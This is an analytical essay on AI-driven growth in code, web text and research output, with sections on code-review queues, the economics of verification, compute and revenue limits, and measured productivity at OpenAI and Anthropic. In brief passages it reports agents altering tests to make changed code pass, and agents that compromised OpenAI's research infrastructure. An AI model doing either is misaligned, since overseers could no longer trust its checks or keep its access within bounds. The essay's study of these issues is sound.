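The best-known figures for this growth probably compare pushes in 2025 with commits in 2026. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, and one push can upload several commits. In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, wrote that the platform had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now receiving 275 million a week, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). A year at that rate would bring about 14 billion, 14 times his figure for 2025. But WIPO's *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), which the UN's intellectual property agency produced with GitHub, puts 2025 at close to 5 billion commits, and GitHub's latest annual report gives 12.9 billion for the 12 months to September 2025. Daigle's 1 billion is closer to the 986 million pushes that AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) cites from GitHub's report for 2025.

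Comparing the same month in two years is safer. Smith (2026) reports in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been accepted into a project, nearly quadrupled. At those rates, commits double about every five months and merged pull requests about every six.

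Commit counts exaggerate the growth in work because agents make more commits than people do for the same amount of work. A GitHub engineer said on the company's blog that an agent working in a loop saves a commit after nearly every action, whereas a person usually saves one after finishing something. Merged pull requests are a better measure, but they don't show whether the software is useful either.

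It is also unclear how much of the growth comes from agents. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, when they started 110 million, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that pull requests with no detected agent also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. GitHub treats its count of agents as a minimum, so undetected AI probably produced some of that growth. By AI Focus's count, public commits doubled in the six months to March 2026, but AI tools accounted for only about 5% of the new total, or roughly a tenth of the increase.

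### AI-written text on the web

AI-written text is harder to count than code, because most of it carries no label and detectors make mistakes. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the best current estimate, based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pages saved before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so the share of them that a detector flags shows how often it mistakes human writing for AI writing. Texts of known origin show how much AI writing it misses. After correction for both errors, the estimate is that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

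That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. About four-fifths of the increase came from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organizations. On the most central sites, the share was 11.6%.

Other studies seem to disagree. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, ran three AI detectors on more than 55,000 articles and found that AI's share of new articles has stayed around 50% since about January 2025 (reported in The Star, *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happned*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on only about 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew puts the share at over a third, though that figure covers only the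 minority of pages with a date.

AI's share of all web pages can rise even while its share of new articles holds steady. If a quarter of the web is new each year and AI writes half of the new pages, an AI share of 20% now would grow to 27.5% in a year and 33% in two years, approaching 50% without passing it. The gap between Pew's 10% and the 24% found by Visokay and colleagues probably has more to do with method than with this effect, since Pew reports what one detector flagged without correcting for its errors.

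Both results are far below a 2022 forecast by Europol, the EU's police agency, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025). A share can't grow exponentially for long. Also, 24% of pages may not be 24% of what people read, because much of the growth is on sites that few others link to.

Almost no web page needs approval before it is published, so the checking is left to readers, search engines and AI companies, which filter text before training on it. Software projects usually check a change before accepting it, so they show more clearly what happens when output grows faster than the capacity to check it.

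### What the extra code is worth

Several companies have tried to compare the volume of AI-assisted code with its value. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes their results and argues that the hard part of software engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it.

GitClear, which analyzes programmers' output, found that people who used AI every day in 2025 produced about four times as much code as people who didn't use it, but that the daily users' productivity had risen by only about 12% from a year earlier. The first figure compares different people, while the second compares the same people at different times. Osmani combines the two when he describes the result as roughly four times the code for a tenth more value. Daily users may have written far more code than their colleagues before they had AI, in which case AI didn't cause most of the fourfold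 difference.

The 12% is also uncertain. GitClear's Bill Harding says that part of it reflects selection, because stronger developers were more common among the AI users. But developers who already used AI a year earlier were compared with a baseline that included some of its benefits, which would understate the gain. The study is good evidence that volume exaggerates the gain, but its data predate the agents of 2026, so it doesn't show by how much today.

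Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as the teams went from low to high use of AI. Developers completed more work and merged considerably more pull requests, but incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times their earlier level, and the median review took 5.4 times as long. If the number of merged pull requests had doubled (Osmani doesn't give a figure), total incidents would have risen almost sevenfold. Following the same teams avoids comparing different people, but the teams chose when to adopt AI and may have changed their staff, projects or deadlines at the same time.

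CodeRabbit, which sells an automated reviewer, compared the code in 320 open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI and 150 that they wrote without it. It found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-assisted ones. The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference, because people may use AI for different kinds of work. Both companies also profit when customers worry about AI's mistakes. Still, the two studies used different methods and both found lower quality, so the value of code may not have grown as fast as its volume.

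### Review as a queue

Code review used to keep up without anyone planning it, Osmani points out, because experienced engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it. Agents have reversed this. Suppose a team's reviewers can clear c changes a day and an average of a new ones arrive. If a is larger than c, the backlog grows by a − c every day. If a is smaller, the backlog has a limit, but waits can still be long. In the simplest model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, the average time from submission to the end of the review is

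1 / (c − a) days

The table shows the result for a team that can review 25 changes a day.

| New changes a day | Average time until reviewed | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 days | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.2 days | 4 |
| 24 | 1 day | 24 |
| 24.5 | 2 days | 49 |
| 40 | Keeps rising | Grows by 15 a day |

A 20% increase in volume, from 20 changes a day to 24, makes the wait five times as long. If Faros's measure of review time includes waiting, the jump it found may therefore reflect a modest rise in volume at teams that were already close to their limit. Agents' pull requests were also 51% larger on average. If larger changes take proportionally longer to review, the team in this example could clear only about 17 a day, and a backlog would build up even if volume stayed at 20.

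A team in this position can let the backlog grow, lower its standards or accept fewer changes. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a growing backlog at the open-source project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 pull requests open in February 2026. Long queues also waste work, because after a while a change no longer fits the current version of the program. It also describes another project, Pi, which accepts fewer changes by automatically closing pull requests from anyone not already trusted. Standards fell in the teams that Faros followed. The number of changes they merged without review rose by 31%, and Osmani writes that nobody had decided to stop reviewing them.

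If submissions quadruple every year, as merged pull requests on GitHub nearly did, a team that can only just review everything today will be able to review a quarter of new changes in a year and a sixteenth in two years. Its total output may grow exponentially, but the amount it reviews will stay the same.

Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company has found the same problem with ideas. Its staff now use Claude to produce far more proposals, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Faster code review would not help much, because somebody still has to decide which ideas matter.

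### The economics of verification

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking will limit growth in the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result can fall only so far, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long the consequences take to appear. So the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check widens. Output may grow exponentially, but they expect that people's capacity to verify it will cap its real value.

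Suppose a report costs $100 to write and $40 to check. If agents write it for $1, the total cost falls from $140 to $41. Cheaper AI would then make almost no difference, because even free writing would leave the $40 cost of checking. This is Amdahl's law again, with checking as the step that doesn't speed up.

A company could save the other $40 by not checking. Suppose an unchecked report has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $100, so the $40 check is worthwhile for society. But if the company would pay only $3,000 of the damage and others the rest, its own expected loss is $30, and it saves money by skipping the check. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to make this choice for work that is cheap to automate and expensive to verify. Measured activity would then rise while hidden errors accumulated. They call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy".

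They also think the supply of good checkers could shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so a company that gives all its routine work to agents trains fewer future experts. Current experts also help train their own replacements when they record what they know.

The argument explains why early AI products did well at tasks such as chat and images, where a person can judge the result in seconds. It also fits the evidence from code review. But it is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues don't use it to measure how fast either cost is changing. Its most doubtful assumption is that people will remain the limit on verification. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools could let each person check much more, and they urge companies and governments to invest in them. They object to using AI as a substitute for that effort, because models with the same blind spots can approve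 one another's mistakes.

People don't always need to check everything. If an inspector examines 300 randomly chosen results and finds no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the results are wrong. The same 300 are enough for a batch of 10,000 or 10 million, so the work of checking this way hardly grows with volume. Sampling works well for routine tasks where occasional errors are tolerable, but badly when one rare error could be disastrous, because a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in a million results.

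### Checking that grows with output

Automated review can grow along with the number of agents. Osmani reports that GitHub's automated reviewer had carried out over 60 million reviews by June 2026, a tenfold rise in less than a year. Reviews grew faster than merged pull requests, although the number of reviews doesn't measure their quality.

Anthropic has better evidence of what such reviews achieve. Claude now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. When Anthropic tested this system on past changes, it found that the system would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. Osmani adds that the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54% with its automated reviewer, and that engineers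 marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as wrong.

But if the number of bugs per line stays the same, catching a third of them makes up for only a 1.5-fold increase in code. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code in 2026 as in 2024, and with that increase about five times as many bugs would get through. The reviewer therefore can't keep up on its own. The code also has to contain fewer bugs per line, or other checks have to catch more of them.

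Using several different reviewers may help. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four automated reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, and 93% of these were flagged by only one of the four. Osmani takes this as a reason to combine reviewers that work differently, but it may also mean that all four missed many bugs. If two independent reviewers each find 50 bugs and only 5 are the same, the usual statistical estimate is that the code contains about 500, most of which neither has found. Specialized reviewers would overlap less than independent ones, so the true number could be lower, but with so little agreement there is no reason to think the four found nearly everything.

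Automated systems can also help people decide what to check most carefully. Osmani cites a study of 33,707 pull requests by agents, about 28% of which merged almost instantly. The researchers used simple clues, such as the size of a change and the types of file it touched, to predict which of the others would need a lot of attention. Osmani similarly has agents sort incoming changes by risk, then reads the riskiest ones carefully.

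Agents' code is slow to review partly because most tools keep the code but discard the agent's reasoning, including the alternatives it considered. The reviewer then has to work out what the change was for. Agents could attach a short record of what they were trying to do and what they ruled out. That would save time, though a person would still have to judge whether the change was worth making.

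Tests and machine-checked proofs keep pace better, because a computer can rerun them at little cost however much code or mathematics the agents produce. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, so mathematicians did not have to check every step, but they still had to check that the formal statement was the one they cared about. Similarly, a proof about software can show only that a program meets its specification. Checking a one-page specification is much easier than checking 10,000 lines of code, but many programs have no specification that covers everything their users want.

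Tests have a similar weakness, and agents can change them. Osmani advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to the program, because an agent that has altered how a program behaves may alter the test to match. Ronacher objects to automated review on the grounds that a machine can't take responsibility for a failure, so people will have to understand what they approve as long as society wants someone to be accountable. That is a strong reason to keep people involved in decisions with serious consequences, but it doesn't require them to read every line.

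### A backlog of security flaws

Security flaws should be unusually easy to check automatically, because an agent can often prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it in a test. Finding them has become much faster. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure widely used software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck in cyber defence had already moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

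The number of flaws found is a poor guide to how much safer software has become, because each flaw still has to be fixed. A maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and release a new version, which users then have to install. Agents can write the repair too, but the maintainer still has to review it. Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, so a tenfold increase in reports may barely increase the number of repairs. More reports can even slow repairs if sorting them takes time away from fixing the most dangerous flaws.

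The backlog could be temporary. Old software contains a finite number of flaws, and maintainers have to fix each one only once. But programmers are adding new code faster than ever, and in CodeRabbit's sample, security problems were 1.5 to 2 times as common in changes written with AI as in those written without it.

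## Whether chips, power and money limit the loops

Everything in the loops takes time on a chip, including every token a model writes, every experiment an agent runs and every automated test or review. Output therefore equals the number of chips in use multiplied by the output per chip. If a company doubles its chips and gets three times as many tokens from each, it can produce six times as many tokens. If its supply of chips stays fixed, further growth has to come from getting more output from each chip.

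### More chips and cheaper answers

The world's supply of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That rate will probably fall, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total supply will slow towards it, since the total can't grow faster than the additions to it for long. Over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth would multiply the supply by about 390, and 2.5-fold growth by about 98.

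Each AI answer has become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

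Multiplying 3.3 by 13 gives 43, but this counts better chips twice, because they add to the total supply of computing and also make each answer cheaper. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dividing 43 by 1.3 to remove the overlap suggests that AI companies could produce about 33 times as much useful output each year.

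Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits, which doesn't increase the number of answers a chip can produce. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition drives the price down. This may explain why the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. With those rates, the simple multiplication would give about 250 and 16, respectively, instead of 43. The rate also varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

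More importantly, the 13-fold figure describes the cost of repeating the same tasks. An AI company gains little from answering last year's questions 43 times as often. It wants its newest models to solve harder problems, and those models can cost more to run. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the price of Claude Mythos at about five times that of earlier models. Benchmarks also leave out the cost of checking whether an answer is good enough to use.

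Companies still want more computing than they can get. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. The price of computing used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. An hour on a chip can become more expensive while each answer becomes cheaper, because better software produces more answers per hour.

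### When researchers have to share chips

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Even a small share of these agents would be an enormous research staff, but agents that think of new training methods also need chips to test them.

Final training runs use a small part of the computing that companies buy for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs for released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Researchers also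 compete with customers for chips. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

How much a limited supply of chips would hold back a large AI workforce depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a company has ten researchers who each produce one idea a week, and enough chips to test ten ideas a week. If it adds 990 AI researchers, it will have 1,000 ideas a week but still test only ten. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a test, the extra researchers add nothing. Economists would then call researchers and chips complements, because each is of little use without the other. But if the researchers can rule out weak ideas by reasoning, the ten they test will be much better than before, and researchers will partly substitute for chips.

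The usual measure of how easily labor can replace chips is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is zero for perfect complements. If σ is below one, adding labor eventually stops helping unless the number of chips also grows, while above one, enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips. The table shows total research effort when the number of chips stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

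| Number of researchers | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, no number of researchers can double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu find that once AI can do all the research, the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ. If σ is above one, r must still exceed one. If σ is exactly one, the threshold for r depends on how important chips are. For example, if chips account for half of research effort, r must exceed two. If σ is below one, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

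### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as pay rose relative to the price of computing. If computing is a good substitute for labor, companies should use much more of it per employee as it becomes relatively cheaper. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When pay rose 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee, which puts σ at 2.58, well above one.

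They then tried a second version, which measures computing by the number of experiments it can run at close to the size of a frontier model. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they couldn't replace these experiments with labor. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

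The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing that year as on final training runs, although the two estimates may define training differently. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not change the estimates of σ, but missing a change in the ratio over time could. This is a particular problem for the second version, which is supposed to measure the number of frontier-sized experiments, because assuming a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that this number never changed.

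Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate some salaries from job postings and similar sources, and their staff numbers included people who don't do research. Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labor can replace human labor, leaves the computing needed for experiments to future research.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

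### Fewer or smaller experiments

Better researchers may need fewer experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 saved computing in Sherburn's tests, which is direct evidence of this, but the tests covered only eight problems and can't show whether the same saving would apply to building a frontier model.

Researchers can also save computing power by running smaller experiments. If tests at a thousandth of the size of a frontier model gave reliable answers, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The number of experiments would rise a thousandfold and then stop growing. To keep removing the bottleneck, AI would have to learn to predict the results of full-sized tests from smaller and smaller ones.

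Eth and Davidson reply that better software makes experiments need less computing, but this is true only if researchers can keep testing on models of a fixed size. If each test has to use a fixed fraction of the computing that goes into the newest model, a company with better software can train a better model on the same chips, but it can't run more tests.

Some algorithms may also be of little use without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute stays at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing. If real algorithms behaved even somewhat like this, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might keep making discoveries they couldn't use.

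So far, the need for computing power seems to reduce the benefit of AI labor without removing it. Todd calculates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even if its researchers became four times as productive, progress would be less than twice as fast.

### The loop through money

The supply of chips can grow as AI improves, because better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. Those chips then help to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their growth condition. The loop's strength is the percentage increase in a company's budget from 1% more capability, multiplied by the percentage increase in capability from 1% more computing and data. If the result is above one, the loop can sustain itself even if algorithms don't improve.

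A weaker money loop still adds to the software loop. Suppose 1% more capability raises the budget by 2%, and 1% more computing and data raises capability by 0.25% (both figures are invented). The money loop then has a strength of 0.5. Adding the software loop's strength of roughly 0.6 gives a total of about 1.1, which is above the threshold of one. The extra chips would also speed up research on algorithms, which would raise the total further.

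This condition assumes that a larger budget buys proportionally more computing, which isn't true when chips are scarce. If a company doubles its budget while the price of computing rises 30%, it gets only 1.54 times as much computing.

In early 2026 the loop seemed to be speeding up. According to Todd, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic accounted for most of the acceleration. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Todd warned that growth might slow once Anthropic could no longer take market share from OpenAI.

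The figures from late 2026 are more mixed. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Two flat months don't establish a trend, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Spending on computing has kept growing, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

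AI companies' revenue doesn't yet cover their spending. In December 2025, Anthropic expected to spend about $9.7 billion that year and earn $4.5 billion, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. The loop therefore depends partly on how much investors expect AI to earn. Their funding lets it run faster than revenue alone would allow, but they can stop it by withdrawing that funding before the technology reaches any limit.

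### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

A company can also increase its computing power by taking over chips that others would have used. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. This gave it computing power equivalent to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips without adding any to the world's supply.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's supply tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the supply.

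The supply would then have to grow much faster to keep up the old pace. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the largest cloud companies had been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling computing every year would require spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

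The money loop could therefore keep speeding up at one or two companies for several years while the world's supply of chips grew no faster than before. Once those companies could no longer get more chips by taking them from other users, progress could continue even if spending stopped growing. The same yearly spending would still buy new and better chips, and companies could still improve their software.

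### Power and permission to build

OpenAI's data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. According to Epoch AI, its computing grew about 17-fold over those two years. Its power grew less than tenfold because newer chips do more calculations per unit of electricity.

OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Going from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion up front. Running costs are small by comparison, so even doubling electricity prices would not make a new data center much more expensive. The wait for a power connection and permission to build is more likely to limit growth than the price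 of electricity.

Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centers in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects canceled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry was on course to spend worldwide in 2026. Opposition on that scale slows the loop only slightly, though it could grow as data centers become larger and more common.

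### Chips designed with AI

AI could also improve the chips themselves, as Google is trying to do with AlphaEvolve. If AI doubled the pace of chip design, each year would bring two years' worth of improvement, and chips would become 69% more cost-effective a year instead of 30%. If spending on chips grew by 70% a year, the total computing power of new chips would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. That would be a large gain, but growth would stay at that rate unless better chips sped up chip design further.

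Designers can raise output without adding raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which strongly affect how quickly a model can produce tokens. By this measure, each unit of raw computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

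However, any new design has to wait for the next generation of chips, and design is only one of the constraints. Li and Bye say the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is the current bottleneck in production. AI could design chips that use this memory more efficiently, but making more of it requires factories.

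## How much measured output and progress have accelerated

The supply of data, checking and chips could limit the loops, but we need measurements to know how fast they are running now. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how their researchers use agents, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic assessing how fast its models were improving. The use of agents has grown enormously, research activity has grown much less, and models are improving at most about twice as fast as before.

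### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

At the start of 2026, the typical researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not on its own costs. The investor Tunguz reports that the median was $14 a day in late March, which means it rose more than 40-fold in under five months, doubling about every 26 days.

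Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, gives a similar rate. It fitted the figures with trends that could change at a breakpoint, so the monthly doubling describes recent growth, not the whole year. Growth was also uneven. By Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, median use reached about $150 a day in June, hardly changed into July, and then climbed to about $600 by late August. A new model or way of working could cause one such jump without causing another. Switching to a more expensive model would also raise the dollar figure even if researchers used no more tokens.

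Monthly doubling can't last long. If it continued for a year from $600, each researcher would use about $2.5 million worth of tokens a day, or $900 million worth a year. For a hypothetical thousand researchers, the annual total would be almost as much as the world spent on AI chips and data centers in 2026. Growth may already have slowed among the heaviest users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers had bills of $23,000 a day by November. If these researchers correspond to August's 90th percentile, their use a little more than tripled in three months, while monthly doubling would have raised it eightfold.

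OpenAI also counts the hours that its agents run. Before June, they ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human labor, or about 25 hours per researcher for each eight-hour workday. Tunguz suggests that this may simply reflect an AI working around the clock while a person works eight hours, since one such agent would account for 24 of the 25 hours.

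An hour of agent time may also be worth much more or less than an hour of a researcher's time. An agent can take minutes to write a program that would take a person all day, or it can spend all night on an approach that the researcher then discards.

### More tokens, slightly more experiments

OpenAI's researchers are also writing code faster and running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company started counting in January 2025. But if Naam's figures for tokens and experiments, 124-fold and 1.6-fold, cover the same months, the elasticity of experiments to tokens is only

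ln 1.6 / ln 124 ≈ 0.1

Several other things affect this ratio, so an elasticity this low doesn't mean agents are nearly useless for research. The true effect of tokens on the number of experiments could also be even smaller than 0.1 suggests. OpenAI points out that its supply of computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so some of the extra experiments would have happened without agents.

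On the other hand, a shortage of chips may have prevented agents from running more experiments. On July 20, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On August 7, it further restricted its Astra model because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Such quick reallocation suggests that few chips are idle, in which case extra agents can't run many more experiments unless the experiments get smaller.

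The two figures may also describe different groups of people. OpenAI's definition of a researcher includes managers and people who build research infrastructure, but OpenAI counts experiments only for people who run them. Suppose 100 people each run ten experiments a month, and agents then allow another 100 to run four each. The total rises by 40%, but the average per experimenter falls from ten to seven.

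Researchers also use many tokens for work that produces no new experiments. In January, they used agents mostly to write code for research and infrastructure. Since then, they have used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. OpenAI says several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. This saves time for both the researchers and the teams that helped them.

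### What agents can finish alone

Success rates are a more direct measure of useful work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how agents did on tasks from researchers, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, on both short and long tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

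By November, agents could finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The success rate varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

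How much time agents save at a given success rate depends on how long it takes to check their work. For example, a researcher might give agents 100 tasks that would each take three hours, spend half an hour (an invented figure) checking each result, and redo the failures by hand.

| Share of tasks that agents finish | Researcher's time without agents | Researcher's time with agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
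| 25% | 300 hours | 275 hours | 1.1 times |
| 46% | 300 hours | 212 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | 300 hours | 113 hours | 2.7 times |

In practice, researchers would do better than this, because they can choose which tasks to delegate and often fix a failed attempt with a hint. But the example shows why an agent that finishes nearly half its tasks may save much less than half of a researcher's time.

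OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction matters a great deal here, because agents still often need help with tasks that take only a few hours. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what agents write at OpenAI, so people still decide what the research is for.

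### Estimates of productivity

Anthropic reports that its engineers now merge eight times as much code a day as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the baseline as 2021 to 2024 and argues that the increase implies a large gain in research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, but the gain from coding agents was more than twofold in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

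If code and all other inputs contribute equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of each, then eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. This assumes, as Kwa does, that each line is as useful and concise as before. If the average line is worth only a quarter as much, the useful amount of code has only doubled, and output is multiplied by √2, or about 1.4. GitClear's results suggest that the value of AI-assisted code may have grown much less than its volume, so Kwa's twofold gain is far from certain.

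METR doubts that staff surveys, such as the March poll behind Anthropic's fourfold estimate, provide strong evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own previous research, which had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

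Controlled experiments would be more reliable, but agents have made them harder to run. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was helping programmers more than it had a year earlier, but called its new data only very weak evidence of the size of the change. It had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a programmer used several agents on different tasks at once.

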